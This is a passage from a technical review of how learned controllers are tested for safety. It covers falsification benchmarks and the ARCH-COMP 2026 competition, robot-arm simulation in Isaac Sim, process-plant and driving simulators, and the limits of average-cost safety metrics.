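The search contributed nothing to the learned controllers' apparent advantage on the steam condenser. The conventional controller failed on the first simulation of every trial, before any optimisation could begin, and it had already failed in the random runs. Its command oscillates and the pressure overshoots the limit. The reverse happened in parking, where the learned controllers failed on the first simulation every time and the conventional one never did. Song and colleagues say they ran the search only on systems that had passed every random run, so it is unclear why the table includes these cases.

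The training algorithm matters as much as the choice between conventional and learned control. In lane keeping, no search found a failure in the DDPG controller, while the other three learned controllers failed in nearly every trial. A result for a system's "learned controller" is therefore of little use without the name of the algorithm that trained it, and another training run with the same algorithm might give a different result.

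In fuel control, which controllers appear to fail depends on the search tool. Both algorithms from Breach found violations by the PPO and A2C controllers and none by the conventional one. S-TaLiRo found violations by the conventional controller and none by the two learned ones. An engineer who used only one of these tools could therefore choose a controller whose failures the other tool would have found.

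The PPO fuel controller also shows why a falsification rate of zero is not evidence of safety. Simulated annealing and SOAR found no failure in a combined 60 trials of 300 simulations each (18,000 simulations). Nelder–Mead found one after 6.8 simulations on average, which suggests that its early inputs happened to lie close to a failure. The zero rates for the reactor and the condenser are somewhat stronger results, because none of four algorithms found a failure, but a fifth might still find one.

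Song and colleagues' data do not quite support their conclusion that existing falsification methods are not effective enough for AI-enabled systems. When a search finds no failures, the search may be poor or the controller may meet its specification, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two. Where the learned controllers did fail, their failures were sometimes easier to find. In lane keeping, every algorithm needed fewer simulations to find a failure in the PPO and A2C controllers than in the conventional one. The data do support the narrower claim that no single algorithm is enough, because each of the four found no failures in at least one system where another did.

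A further experiment combined the two kinds of controller. When the fuel system switched between them at random once per second, Nelder–Mead found violations in 29 of 30 trials and CMA-ES in all 30. With random switching every 0.1 seconds, no algorithm found any. Song and colleagues recommend a scheme that hands control to whichever controller suits the current situation. It did well on their other measures, but in the reactor it failed in between 1 and 11 of 30 trials, depending on the search algorithm. Averaging the two commands failed in one of 120 trials, and the learned controllers had never failed on their own.

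### Later methods for learned controllers

These results are from 2022, and both training methods and search tools have changed since. One line of work uses the network's internal activity to guide the search. *FalsifAI*, which Zhang, Lyu and colleagues published the same year, does this with time-aware coverage criteria, which measure how much of the network's behaviour over time the tests have exercised. This helps the search find new inputs to try when the robustness offers no direction. However, a test suite can achieve high coverage without triggering the network's worst behaviour.

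*Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (2024) names two practical obstacles. Large networks make each simulation slow, and engineers usually have several safety requirements, which they join with "and" into one specification. It uses synthesised proxy programs in place of the real system.

A third line of work examines whether learned control changes the model itself. In *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Yusuf and Gaaloul (2025) compare conventional and learned versions of all nine systems except the water tank. On average, the learned versions have 25.7% more blocks with core functions and 20.5% more connections. Yusuf and Gaaloul regard this as a challenge for verification. The added structure may well make verification harder for an engineer who has to read the model, and extra blocks can slow each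 simulation. But an ordinary falsification tool does not inspect the blocks, so their number is a poor guide to how easily a search will find a failure.

### The 2026 falsification competition

ARCH-COMP's falsification category provides more recent results on a different set of models. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes an edition with eight tools. The rules specify ten trials per requirement and up to 1,500 simulations per trial, five times the limit that Song and colleagues used. The results also include a baseline that picks inputs uniformly at random.

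| Model | Example of a requirement | Learned part |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic transmission | Speed stays below 120 for 20 s | None |
| Fuel control | Deviation of the air-to-fuel ratio stays below 0.007 from 11 s to 50 s | None |
| Levitating magnet | Position settles near its reference after every change | Neural network controller |
| Chasing cars | Gap between the last two of five cars stays at or below 40 for 100 s | None |
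| F-16 ground collision avoidance | Altitude stays above zero for 15 s | None |
| Steam condenser | Pressure stays between 87 and 87.5 from 30 s to 35 s | Recurrent neural network controller |
| Pacemaker | Between 8 and 15 paces in 10 s | None |
| Five synthetic benchmarks | Output stays below 20 for 24 s | The whole model |

Only the magnet and the condenser contain a learned controller. The synthetic benchmarks are models trained on input and output traces and have no separate plant and controller. The competition therefore mainly tests search algorithms, and most of its results concern conventional control.

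Two of the plants also appear in the benchmark of Song and colleagues. That benchmark limits the fuel deviation to 0.2, almost 30 times the competition's limit of 0.007. Its condenser controllers are trained by reinforcement learning, whereas the competition's condenser is controlled by a recurrent network, which carries information over from earlier time steps.

Participants test the models under two rules for input signals. The first lets them use any piecewise continuous signal within the permitted range and choose how to represent it numerically. The second fixes the format, usually to a signal that is constant between evenly spaced steps. One requirement for the transmission model is that the car must stay in first gear for at least 2.5 seconds after every shift into it. Ψ-TaLiRo, the Python successor of S-TaLiRo, used smooth signals under the first rule and found no violation in ten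 trials. With the stepped signals of the second rule, it found one in every trial, after about ten simulations on average. Presumably, abrupt pedal movements provoke the fault, and the smooth signals could not produce them.

Several tools replace the slow model with a faster approximation, search that, and check any failure on the original. ARIsTEO fits a simple input-output equation, FlexiFal fits a decision tree, and FalCAuN fits a finite automaton. CRLFal trains a reinforcement learning agent to drive the system into a violation. ATheNA adds guidance that its developers wrote by hand for each requirement after studying the model. Ψ-TaLiRo builds a statistical model of the robustness.

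ForeSee is designed for requirements that combine quantities on different scales. One transmission requirement says that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the car's speed must stay below 35 for the first four seconds. To violate it, an input must keep the engine below 3,000 while the car reaches 35. The robustness is the larger of the engine's peak minus 3,000 and 35 minus the peak speed. If the engine reaches 3,400, the robustness is 400 whatever the car's speed, so it gives the optimiser no information about speed until the engine is very close to its limit. ForeSee avoids comparing the two numbers by choosing one part of the formula and searching on that part alone. With stepped inputs, it needed 108 simulations on average for this requirement, compared with 157 for random search.

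GLLMPro, introduced in 2026, uses a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5, to generate test inputs. It gives GPT-5 the requirement, the signal names and the robustness of earlier tests, then runs the valid inputs that GPT-5 returns. For the speed limit of 120, the first input violated the requirement in all ten trials. Random search and ATheNA found no violation in ten trials each, even though ATheNA's handwritten guidance favours high throttle and low braking. GPT-5 could presumably choose full throttle and no braking immediately because the signals are called "throttle" and "brake". The benchmark may also have been in GPT-5's training data, since the transmission model has been public for about a decade. The advantage disappears when the failing input is less obvious. GLLMPro needed 161 simulations on average to make the car leave fourth gear too soon, while random search needed 48.

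Random search is a useful baseline because many of the requirements are easy to break. With stepped inputs, it broke most of the transmission requirements in every trial. A few requirements are much harder to break. One requirement for the chasing cars is that, within the 30 seconds after any moment in the first 65 seconds, a five-second stretch must begin in which the gap between the last two cars stays at least 8. Random search found no violation in 15,000 simulations, which puts the failing share of the permitted inputs below about 0.02%. CRLFal, an optimiser, nevertheless found a violation in eight of ten trials, after about 44 simulations on average.

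The magnet's neural network controller narrowly fails its requirement, and loosening the requirement slightly makes failures harder to find. Whenever the position is off by more than 0.005 plus 3% of the reference, it must return to within that tolerance in about two seconds and stay there for one second. With freely chosen signals, random search found a violation in all ten trials, after 39 simulations on average. When the organisers raised the 3% to 4%, random search found no violations in ten trials, although ForeSee still found violations in nine.

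No reported run made the steam condenser's recurrent network fail. The random baseline again gives an upper bound of about 0.02% on the share of inputs that cause a failure. However, the steam flow can vary only between 3.99 and 4.01, within 0.25% of 4, so the result covers only small disturbances around one operating point. A real condenser would probably see larger changes.

Khandait and colleagues do not name a winner, and the test conditions were too unequal to pick one. CRLFal was limited to 100 simulations instead of 1,500, which makes its results more impressive. Ψ-TaLiRo had to divide its 1,500 simulations among all the requirements of a model. FlexiFal's developers chose some of its settings by trial and error on each problem, and the results do not include the simulations used for this.

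Part-X, one of the algorithms in Ψ-TaLiRo, is meant to provide some information about safety even when a search finds no violation. It divides the input space into regions, estimates the robustness in each with a statistical model, and reports a 95% confidence interval for the share of inputs that violate the requirement. Khandait and colleagues do not analyse these intervals in depth, and some are hard to take literally. For a requirement that each of the five chasing cars keep its distance from the next, Part-X itself found violations in 19 of 20 trials, yet the reported upper limit is zero. It is also zero for the chasing-cars requirement that CRLFal violated in eight of ten trials. An upper limit of zero here therefore does not mean that no failure exists, because the failing regions may be too small to register or the statistical model may have missed them.

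The interval also depends on which input signals are allowed. For the first-gear requirement, it is 0% to 0% with smooth signals and 22% to 59% with stepped ones.

### Checking the reported failures

*ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report* (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, 2021) describes the first edition of the competition to include an independent check of the reported counterexamples. The check revealed configuration errors and computational discrepancies, so some of the reported failures had come from the experimental set-up.

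Such discrepancies are more likely to matter in falsification because the search stops at the first negative value, which is often only slightly below zero. A different version of Simulink or a different way of interpolating the input can make the result positive. Participants run their tools on their own machines with different software versions, so this can easily happen.

The check is now a regular part of the competition. For each submitted input, the organisers test whether it lies in the permitted range, whether it violates the requirement, and whether the reported robustness agrees with the verdict. In 2026, they could not confirm the violations that FalCAuN reported for the hard chasing-cars requirement under the first input rule. FalCAuN samples the signals only at discrete times, so it can miss a moment between samples when the requirement was met.

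Another disagreement was about rounding. In one fuel control mode, the throttle angle must be below 61.2 degrees, and the validator rejected some of ARIsTEO's inputs because the angle was exactly 61.2. The actual angles were slightly smaller, but the file format had rounded them up. Khandait and colleagues consider both sides correct.

The validator still does not support the F-16 model or the synthetic benchmarks, although Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025) had announced support for the latter a year earlier in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*. It also checks only the failures that tools report. If a configuration error causes a tool to miss a violation, the tool records an unsuccessful trial and the validator has no input to rerun.

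### How representative the models are

Song and colleagues call their systems "industry-level", but outsiders cannot easily compare them with what companies use. The broadest evidence comes from Yusuf and Gaaloul's *An Empirical Study of Architectural Shift from Traditional to AI-Enabled Simulink Controllers* (September 2026). They sorted the controller blocks in 62 Simulink models by function, 31 with conventional controllers and 31 with AI-enabled ones, and surveyed 13 practitioners.

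The study reflects published research more than industrial practice. Its models come from open repositories, MathWorks examples, earlier ARCH-COMP editions and previous research. That research includes *FalsifAI*, Mosaic (a safety analysis framework that Xie, Song and colleagues presented in 2023) and the benchmark of Song and colleagues. Yusuf and Gaaloul acknowledge that proprietary models may differ.

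Infrastructure (subsystems, ports and interfaces) makes up 69% of the blocks in the conventional controllers and 72% in the AI-enabled ones. The control law itself takes up very little space, so replacing a conventional controller with a network leaves most of the model recognisable.

The most important finding for safety is that blocks that enforce limits appear in 32.3% of the conventional controllers but only 12.9% of the AI-enabled ones. These include saturation blocks, which cap a command at a fixed maximum, and rate limiters, which cap how fast it can change. Yusuf and Gaaloul explain that developers of learned controllers tend to handle limits during training, for example by penalising violations in the reward. A penalty makes violations less likely but, unlike a saturation block, does not guarantee that the command stays within the cap. A reviewer can also see a saturation block in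 the model, but not a penalty applied during training.

Of the 31 AI-enabled controllers, 23 use the same standard wrapper for reinforcement learning, and none of these contains a limit block. Of the other eight, which use fuzzy logic or other neural networks, four have one, a higher share than among the conventional controllers. The apparent effect of AI on the percentages may therefore come largely from this one wrapper. The conventional controllers also vary by type. Eight of the 11 PID controllers have limit blocks, but none of the six model predictive controllers does, probably because they build limits into their optimisation. A controller without a limit block may still enforce a limit, but the reviewer has to look for it elsewhere.

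Practitioners may not have noticed that limit-enforcing blocks are rarer in the AI-enabled controllers than in the conventional ones. They looked at screenshots of 12 models and rated how essential each group of blocks was, on a scale from one to five. Limit-enforcing blocks scored 3.1 on average in the AI-enabled controllers and 2.5 in the conventional ones. Yusuf and Gaaloul suspect that people mistook other signal-processing blocks for limits. With only 13 participants, recruited through colleagues and professional networks, these results are only suggestive. Only five of the 13 correctly classified the steam condenser's neural network as AI-enabled, because it sits among the same blocks and feedback loops as a conventional controller.

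## Simulated robot cells and process plants

Song and colleagues and ARCH-COMP use Simulink models that describe each plant by a few signals, such as a pressure or a speed. A robot arm that pushes a peg into a hole is harder to describe this way, because the forces depend on exactly where the peg and the hole touch. Researchers who test learned controllers for robots therefore use physics simulators, which compute the contacts from the objects' shapes. Simulators for process plants use equations for flow, heat and chemical reactions.

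### What Isaac Sim and Isaac Lab compute

Isaac Sim is a robot simulator from the chip maker NVIDIA. It combines a physics engine, PhysX, with a renderer that produces camera images by tracing rays of light. Isaac Lab is a framework built on top of it for training and testing learned controllers. NVIDIA's report *Isaac Lab* (2025) sets out what happens in each control step:

1. The framework takes the controller's action and clips or rescales it if necessary.
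2. An actuator model converts the action into joint torques. It can include friction, limits on torque and speed, and a delay of several steps that imitates slow communication.
3. PhysX finds the bodies that touch, computes the forces between them and moves everything forward by a short time. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a fixed number of substeps.
4. The framework checks whether the run should end, computes the reward, resets finished runs and returns new observations to the controller.

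A safety check written as a condition for ending the run happens only in the fourth step, so it can miss a collision that begins and ends between two control steps. The simulated contact sensor helps because it can keep a short history of contacts, but in its basic form it reports the net normal force on a body. If the arm clamps a worker's hand against a table, the forces on the two sides of the hand nearly cancel, and the reading is close to zero. To detect the clamping, the tester has to set the sensor to report the force from each body separately.

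Isaac Lab also simulates cameras, motion sensors and laser scanners. Its scanner measures all distances at a single instant, whereas a real rotating scanner measures them one after another. The simulation therefore leaves out the distortion caused by movement during a sweep. For example, a person walking at 1.6 m/s moves about 5 cm during a 30 ms sweep.

Isaac Lab's main attraction is speed. It copies a scene thousands of times and keeps the copies in the memory of the graphics processor (GPU), where the neural network also runs. In NVIDIA's test of an arm that opens a cabinet drawer, eight GPUs ran more than 1.6 million control steps per second, including training time. At that rate, three million runs of 300 steps each take less than ten minutes, while a physical arm at 60 steps per second would need almost six months.

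If none of the three million runs failed, the 3/n rule would put the failure rate below one in a million. Simulation at this speed almost eliminates sampling error, but not errors in the physics. Every run uses the same contact model, so more runs will not reveal a failure that the model cannot produce. Simulation is also slower when the controller relies on cameras, since rendering the images usually takes longer than computing the physics.

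### Isaac Sim, Gazebo and MuJoCo

Gazebo is an older open-source simulator that many engineers use with ROS, the standard software for connecting the parts of a robot. MuJoCo is a physics engine, now maintained by Google DeepMind, popular in reinforcement learning research. In *NVIDIA Isaac Sim*, Gao, Pagnucco and colleagues (2026) compare all three. The table lists their ratings of physics and sensors alongside each tool's speed and licence.

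| | Isaac Sim | Gazebo | MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | PhysX, with detailed shape models for parts that fit together | Depends on the chosen engine (ODE, DART, Bullet or Simbody) | Its own engine, which treats contacts as slightly soft |
| Materials | Rigid and deformable bodies, cloth, fluids | Rigid bodies | Rigid and deformable bodies, cloth |
| Sensing | Strong, with ray-traced cameras rendered in parallel | Strong, without ray tracing | Partial, without ray tracing |
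| Speed | Thousands of parallel runs on a GPU | Usually one scene at a time on a CPU | CPU, with newer GPU versions |
| Licence | Open-source code that needs some proprietary NVIDIA components | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 |

Gao and colleagues conclude that Isaac Sim is the most comprehensive of the simulators they compare. One of the four authors works at NVIDIA. Their ratings cover which features exist, not how accurate those features are, so "strong" support for sensors does not show that the simulated readings match real ones. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that Isaac Sim needs expensive hardware and complicated configuration, which may put off smaller research teams.

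NVIDIA's *Isaac SIM* page, updated in July 2026, describes the platform as open source. Access to the source code matters for safety tests because a reviewer may want to know how the simulator computed a contact force. With Gazebo and MuJoCo, the reviewer can read all the code that produced the result.

The best choice depends on the requirement. Any of the three can test whether an arm stops before it reaches a person, because that depends on distances and speeds. Whether the arm jams a threaded part depends on fine details of contact, so the shape models in PhysX are useful there. In Gazebo, such a result could change with the choice of engine, so a report that names only "Gazebo" omits an important detail.

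### Eight tasks for a simulated arm

*Towards Building AI-CPS with NVIDIA Isaac Sim* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2023) presents a benchmark of eight tasks for the Franka Panda, an arm with seven joints. The tasks are reaching a point, stacking one cube on another, inserting a peg into a hole, balancing a ball on a tray, catching a thrown ball, pushing a ball into a hole, opening a door, and placing a cloth on a table.

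The abstract of the 2023 preprint calls this a "public industrial benchmark". The version published in 2024 still has "industrial" in its title, but its abstract calls it only a "public benchmark". The later description seems right because, although inserting a peg resembles assembling circuit boards, the scenes contain no production line or people.

The learned controllers receive the state of the arm and the object, and they command each joint. Zhou and colleagues tried to train them with five reinforcement learning algorithms: PPO, TRPO, SAC, TD3 and DDPG. Only PPO and TRPO produced controllers that worked. The other three are off-policy algorithms, which reuse stored data from earlier versions of the controller, and Zhou and colleagues suspect that these perform poorly on the highly correlated data from thousands of parallel runs. But in Song and colleagues' benchmark, DDPG trained the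 only lane-keeping controller that no search could make fail, so an algorithm's results in one simulator are a poor guide to its results in another.

Zhou and colleagues then ran each working controller 100 times from random starting configurations. All succeeded in over 90% of runs except the PPO controllers for peg insertion (85%) and door opening (89%). Adding random noise to the actions lowered the success rate by less than five percentage points in most tasks, and by more in tasks that require precision.

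With only 100 runs, these rates are approximate. The 95% confidence interval for a rate of 85% is about 77% to 91%, so the difference between 85% and 89% could easily be due to chance. A few hundred thousand runs would have been feasible in this simulator and would have made the figures almost exact.

### Success as a safety requirement

*MORTAR* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reuses five of the tasks and states their STL specifications. It adds a stricter version for three tasks. The table gives the distances in metres.

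| Task | Specification | Stricter limit |
|---|---|---|
| Point reaching | At some moment, the finger is within 0.24 of the target | 0.06 |
| Cube stacking | At some moment, the cube is within 0.024 of the target and not below it | 0.012 |
| Peg in hole | From 4 s to 5 s, the peg stays within 0.12 of the hole | – |
| Ball balancing | From 1 s to 5 s, the ball stays within 0.25 of the tray's position | 0.1 |
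| Ball catching | At some moment, the ball is within 0.1 of the tool | – |

All five specifications concern task success rather than harm. Wang and colleagues explicitly define the safety requirement as completing the task. In the original benchmark, Zhou and colleagues also use the specifications to check whether the arm completed its task.

These formulas could reward the wrong behaviour if a worker stood beside the simulated arm. The arm would satisfy the point-reaching specification even if it hit the worker on its way to the target, and would violate it by stopping because the worker was in the way. Three of the five formulas require the goal to be met only at a single moment, so stacking a cube counts as a success even if the cube topples immediately afterwards.

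Zhou and colleagues measure dangerous behaviour separately, but their search for failures did not use this measure. Noise in the actions increased dangerous behaviour most in cube stacking and ball balancing, which they attribute to the small size of the target cube and the tray. This suggests that by danger they mainly mean losing control of the object.

Whether a controller counts as safe also depends heavily on the distance limit. Wang and colleagues' PPO controller for ball balancing succeeds in 98% of runs when the limit is 0.25 m, but the same controller succeeds in 21% when the limit is 0.1 m. The 98% figure therefore mostly reflects the choice of limit.

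### What the falsification test adds

The falsification tool that Zhou and colleagues built for the benchmark varies only the starting configuration, such as the position of the object or the target. The RTAMT monitoring library computes the robustness. The tool can select the next configuration at random, with Nelder–Mead, or with dual annealing, which combines random jumps with local search. Zhou and colleagues ran 30 trials per controller, each with up to 300 simulations.

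Dual annealing found failures most often overall, but random search had one more success in two cases, against the TRPO controllers for ball pushing and peg insertion. Nelder–Mead did poorly, although it had found failures in Song and colleagues' fuel controllers that other algorithms missed. Zhou and colleagues suggest that it gets stuck because the robustness has many local minima in these tasks.

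Zhou and colleagues conclude that even well-trained controllers can fail under such a search, which the success rates had already shown. If a controller succeeds in 85% of random runs, a random search should find a failure after roughly seven simulations. Even if the controller succeeded in 99% of runs, a random search of 300 runs would find a failure about 95% of the time.

The number of successful trials therefore hardly distinguishes a controller that fails in 15% of runs from one that fails in 1%. Falsification becomes much more informative when failures are too rare for random runs to find, say one in 100,000. It would also be more informative if the search could vary conditions that the random runs held fixed, such as friction, the weight of the peg or the delay in the commands, all of which Isaac Lab can vary.

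### Correcting unsafe actions

Wang and colleagues designed MORTAR to reduce the number of violations without retraining the controller. It uses a second, smaller neural network to predict the robustness of the whole run from the current state and the proposed action. If the prediction is negative, MORTAR changes the action in small steps in the direction that raises it. This takes 1.3 ms per control step on average and brings the total to 8.8 ms, which is within the 16.7 ms available to a controller that runs 60 times a second.

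To train the predictor, Wang and colleagues recorded 5,000 runs for each task and controller. They added noise to the actions because a good controller would have produced too few failures to learn from. They labeled every action with the robustness of the entire run. This is crude because a sensible action early in a run gets a bad label if the arm drops the cube four seconds later.

They compare MORTAR with SafeExp, an earlier safe reinforcement learning method. SafeExp learns a linear model of how each action affects the constraint and adjusts the action if the model predicts a violation. The table converts some of their success rates into violations per 100 runs.

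| Task and controller | No correction | SafeExp | MORTAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peg in hole, PPO | 18 | 26 | 14 |
| Peg in hole, TRPO | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Ball catching, PPO | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Ball catching, TRPO | 3 | 40 | 1 |
| Ball balancing, TRPO | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Ball balancing, PPO, stricter limit | 79 | 80 | 71 |
| Point reaching, TRPO, stricter limit | 29 | 79 | 27 |

The safety layer SafeExp caused many of the violations it is supposed to prevent. In ball catching, a PPO controller that never failed on its own failed in 30% of runs when SafeExp was added. Wang and colleagues suggest that SafeExp's linear model is too simple for these tasks. Adding such a layer without testing it together with the controller could make a robot fail more often.

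MORTAR mostly helps, but the gains are small. It leaves 14 violations per 100 runs in peg insertion with the PPO controller, which would be far too many if a violation meant an injury. Wang and colleagues write that MORTAR has the highest success rate in every task under the standard limits. Their results contradict this for ball balancing with TRPO, where MORTAR introduced seven violations per 100 runs. A later table in the paper lists no violations for that case, so one of the figures may be an error.

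### The distance between a robot and a person

A factory safety requirement looks quite different. One example is the ISO rule for speed and separation monitoring. Its full formula for the required distance Sp, called the protective separation distance, is

Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

- Sh is the distance the person can cover while the arm reacts and brakes.
- Sr is the distance the arm covers before it begins to brake.
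- Ss is the distance the arm covers while braking.
- C is the distance a body part can reach into the sensed zone before the sensor detects it.
- Zd is the uncertainty in the person's measured position.
- Zr is the uncertainty in the arm's position.

Suppose the person walks at 1.6 m/s and the arm moves towards them at 1 m/s. The arm reacts in 0.1 s and then brakes at 2.5 m/s², stopping 0.4 s later. Sh is then 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 m, Sr is 0.1 m and Ss is 0.2 m. With C = 0.1 m, Zd = 0.05 m and Zr = 0.01 m, the required separation is 1.26 m. If the arm moves at half that speed, braking takes 0.2 s and the required separation drops to 0.74 m.

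The person's own movement accounts for most of the distance in both cases. The limit also changes with the arm's speed, unlike the fixed distances in Zhou and colleagues' benchmark. To check it, a simulator has to record the person's position and the arm's speed at the same time, and model the brakes realistically.

Isaac Sim could do this. Gao and colleagues note that it comes with human characters, including a factory worker, and cite work on the safety of mobile robots in warehouses shared with people. Zhou and colleagues' eight tasks include neither a person nor a separation requirement. *MANIGUARD* (2026), a more recent benchmark for robot manipulation, is at least designed to evaluate safety against explicit specifications.

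The closest match is probably human-robot-gym, a benchmark suite from the Technical University of Munich. It uses MuJoCo to simulate a robot arm next to a person whose movements come from motion-capture recordings. It also offers a guard that stops the arm before contact, similar to the one in *A General Safety Framework*. The separation rule appears mostly in studies of single robot cells, such as those by Parma and colleagues and in *Distributed Virtual Model Control*, and each study makes its own assumptions.

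### Three simulated process plants

A process plant usually becomes dangerous when a pressure, temperature or liquid level leaves its permitted range. The following table compares three environments that researchers use to train and test learned controllers for such plants.

| | Tennessee Eastman process | Stirred tank in PC-Gym | Industrial Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | 50 variables; the controller receives 41 measurements | Concentration and temperature | Six observed values and several hidden ones |
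| Actions | 11 valves and the speed of a stirrer | Temperature of the cooling jacket | Changes to three settings, called velocity, gain and shift |
| Constraints | Limits on pressure, temperature and three liquid levels | Chosen by the user, such as a temperature range | No safety limits |
| Disturbances | 20 predefined ones | Changes in the temperature and concentration of the feed | Changing load and random noise |
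| Shutdown | Yes | Optional: a run can end at the first violation | No |

James Downs and Ernest Vogel, two engineers at Eastman Chemical, published the Tennessee Eastman process in 1993. They based it on a real plant but disguised the chemicals. Gases react to form two liquid products, and the plant separates these from the unused gas, which it recycles. Simulated disturbances include changes in the feed, a slow drift in the reaction and sticking valves. The controller receives some composition measurements only every 6 or 15 minutes.

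This is the only one of the three with a built-in distinction between abnormal operation and an emergency. Each critical variable has an operating limit, which the controller should respect, and a shutdown limit, at which the simulated plant stops.

| Variable | Operating limits | Shutdown limits |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor pressure | At most 2,895 kPa | 3,000 kPa |
| Reactor temperature | At most 150 °C | 175 °C |
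| Reactor level | 11.8 to 21.3 m³ | 2 and 24 m³ |
| Separator level | 3.3 to 9.0 m³ | 1 and 12 m³ |
| Stripper level | 3.5 to 6.6 m³ | 1 and 8 m³ |

These limits can be written directly in STL, but with the usual problem of mixed units. Suppose the pressure is 20 kPa below its shutdown limit and the temperature is 10 °C below its own. Relative to the gap between the operating and shutdown limits, the pressure is closer to a shutdown, with 19% of its gap left compared with 40% for the temperature. A falsification tool that uses the raw numbers would wrongly concentrate on the temperature, because 10 is smaller than 20.

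Many papers that mention the Tennessee Eastman process use recorded data from it to test fault-detection algorithms, not controllers. This is an open-loop test, so a good score does not show that anything would have prevented a shutdown.

PC-Gym, which comes mainly from researchers at Imperial College London, is a collection of smaller process models for reinforcement learning. Its best-known model is a stirred tank in which a chemical reaction gives off heat, like the reactor in Song and colleagues' benchmark. In simplified form, the equations are

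dC/dt = (q/V)(C_in − C) − k(T)C

dT/dt = (q/V)(T_in − T) + h·k(T)C + a(T_c − T)

Here C is the concentration of the reactant, T the temperature, q the flow through a tank of volume V, and T_c the temperature of the cooling jacket. The constants h and a describe the heat of the reaction and the strength of the cooling. The reaction rate k(T) = k₀e^(−E/RT) rises steeply with temperature. With E/R = 8,750 K, a common textbook value, the rate doubles between 350 K and 360 K. A hotter tank produces more heat, which raises its temperature further, and a controller that reacts too slowly can fail to stop the rise.

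PC-Gym lets users define the constraints, which is convenient but makes results harder to compare, because two papers can both report no violations in the PC-Gym reactor while using different temperature limits. PC-Gym also provides a model predictive controller that uses the exact equations, so users can see how far a learned controller falls short of a nearly ideal one.

Siemens researchers published the Industrial Benchmark in 2017. It reproduces features that make industrial control difficult, such as delayed effects, hidden variables and noise that depends on the operating point, rather than modelling a particular plant. The reward is −(consumption + 3 × fatigue), where fatigue stands for wear. A controller can therefore offset a period of severe wear by saving enough energy, and no level of wear counts as a failure. Researchers who use the benchmark to support a safety claim have to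 add their own limit.

The number of violations also depends on how a run ends. A Tennessee Eastman run ends when the plant shuts down, so it contains at most one shutdown. If a stirred-tank run continues after a violation, a temperature that stays slightly too high for 20 steps counts as 20 violations, which makes it look 20 times as bad as an emergency stop. A fair comparison requires both the share of runs with any violation and the size of the worst violation.

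### General suites and average costs

Researchers who develop a new algorithm for safe reinforcement learning often test it on general suites instead of industrial models, partly because a general suite comes with a safety signal, ready-made algorithms and published results for comparison. The Tennessee Eastman process, for example, has decades of results for conventional control but no standard reward or cost for reinforcement learning.

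The two best-known suites are Safety-Gymnasium and safe-control-gym. In a typical Safety-Gymnasium task, a simulated robot in MuJoCo has to reach a goal without entering marked hazards. safe-control-gym, from the University of Toronto, contains a pole balanced on a cart and two simplified quadrotors. It provides their equations of motion, so users can compare conventional and learned controllers on the same task. It can also disturb the actions, the measurements or the motion.

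Even within such a suite, authors tend to pick the simplest task. Vector Institute's *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym* describes experiments with five kinds of learned controller, all on the cart and pole for simplicity. One is PPO with a safety layer of the same type as SafeExp. Success on a simple task is weak evidence for such a layer. A linear model may well be adequate for a cart and pole, but in Wang and colleagues' results it made an arm drop balls that it had previously caught.

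Safety-Gymnasium gives the controller two numbers after every step, a reward for progress and a cost for unsafe behaviour. The cost might be 1 for each step inside a hazard and 0 otherwise. The aim is to maximise the average total reward per run while keeping the average total cost at or below a limit d:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

Many algorithms handle this by maximising R − λC, where λ sets the weight of the penalty for unsafe behaviour. They raise λ while the average C is above d and lower it while the average is below. If entering a hazard saves time, training tends to settle near the limit d, because using any remaining allowance could increase the reward.

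A common choice is d = 25 for runs of 1,000 steps. Two controllers that behave very differently can both meet this limit over 100 runs. Suppose the first spends 25 steps in a hazard in every run, while the second spends none in 95 runs and 500 in each of the other five. Both have an average cost of 25, although the first violates the safety rule in every run. If the hazard were the space around a worker and the controller acted 60 times a second, the second would spend more than eight seconds too close to the worker in each of its five bad runs.

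A limit d on the average cost also limits the share of runs with a violation, but only if d is very small. When every violation adds at least 1 to a run's cost C, Markov's inequality gives P(C ≥ 1) ≤ E[C]. With a limit of 25, every run could therefore contain a violation. To guarantee from the average alone that at most 1% of runs have a violation, d would have to be 0.01 or less.

Other measures can distinguish the two controllers. The share of runs with a violation is 100% for the first and 5% for the second. The average cost of the worst 5% of runs, known as the conditional value at risk, is 25 for the first and 500 for the second. These two measures rank the controllers in opposite order, so the choice of controller depends on whether frequent small violations or rare long ones do more harm.

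For a rule like protective separation, the natural limit is d = 0. Costs cannot be negative, so a true average of zero would mean that violations have zero probability. A test can only estimate that average, however, so the 3/n rule still applies when no run incurs a cost. The final score also excludes violations during training, which is acceptable in a simulator but not if the controller keeps learning on the factory floor.

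## Driving simulators in which other traffic reacts

Other drivers respond to what a car does, so a closed-loop test of a car has to include their responses. If the car pulls into a gap that is too small, for example, the driver behind will usually brake. In a simulated reactor, by contrast, a disturbance such as a change in the feed does not depend on the controller's actions.

### What a driving simulator computes

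A driving simulator advances in short time steps, often of 0.05 or 0.1 s. In each step it updates four things:

1. The motion of the car under test, given its steering, throttle and brakes. Simple models treat the car as a bicycle, while detailed ones compute the tyres, the suspension and even the bending of the body.
2. The movements of other road users, which may follow a script, a rule or a learned model.
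3. The state of the traffic rules. The simulator changes the lights and records collisions, red-light violations and departures from the lane.
4. The sensor readings, such as camera images and laser distances, on which the driving software bases its next command.

A common rule for other cars is the intelligent driver model. It computes a car's acceleration from its speed v, the gap s to the car ahead, and the speed Δv at which the gap is closing:

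acceleration = a[1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²], where s\* = s₀ + vT + vΔv/(2√(ab))

Here v₀ is the driver's preferred speed, s₀ the smallest acceptable gap, T the preferred time gap, and a and b the comfortable rates of acceleration and braking. Suppose a driver is travelling at 20 m/s and prefers 30 m/s, with s₀ = 2 m, T = 1.5 s and a = 1 m/s². The car under test cuts in 16 m ahead at the same speed. The desired gap s\* is 32 m, so the driver brakes at about 3.2 m/s² and the cars don't collide.

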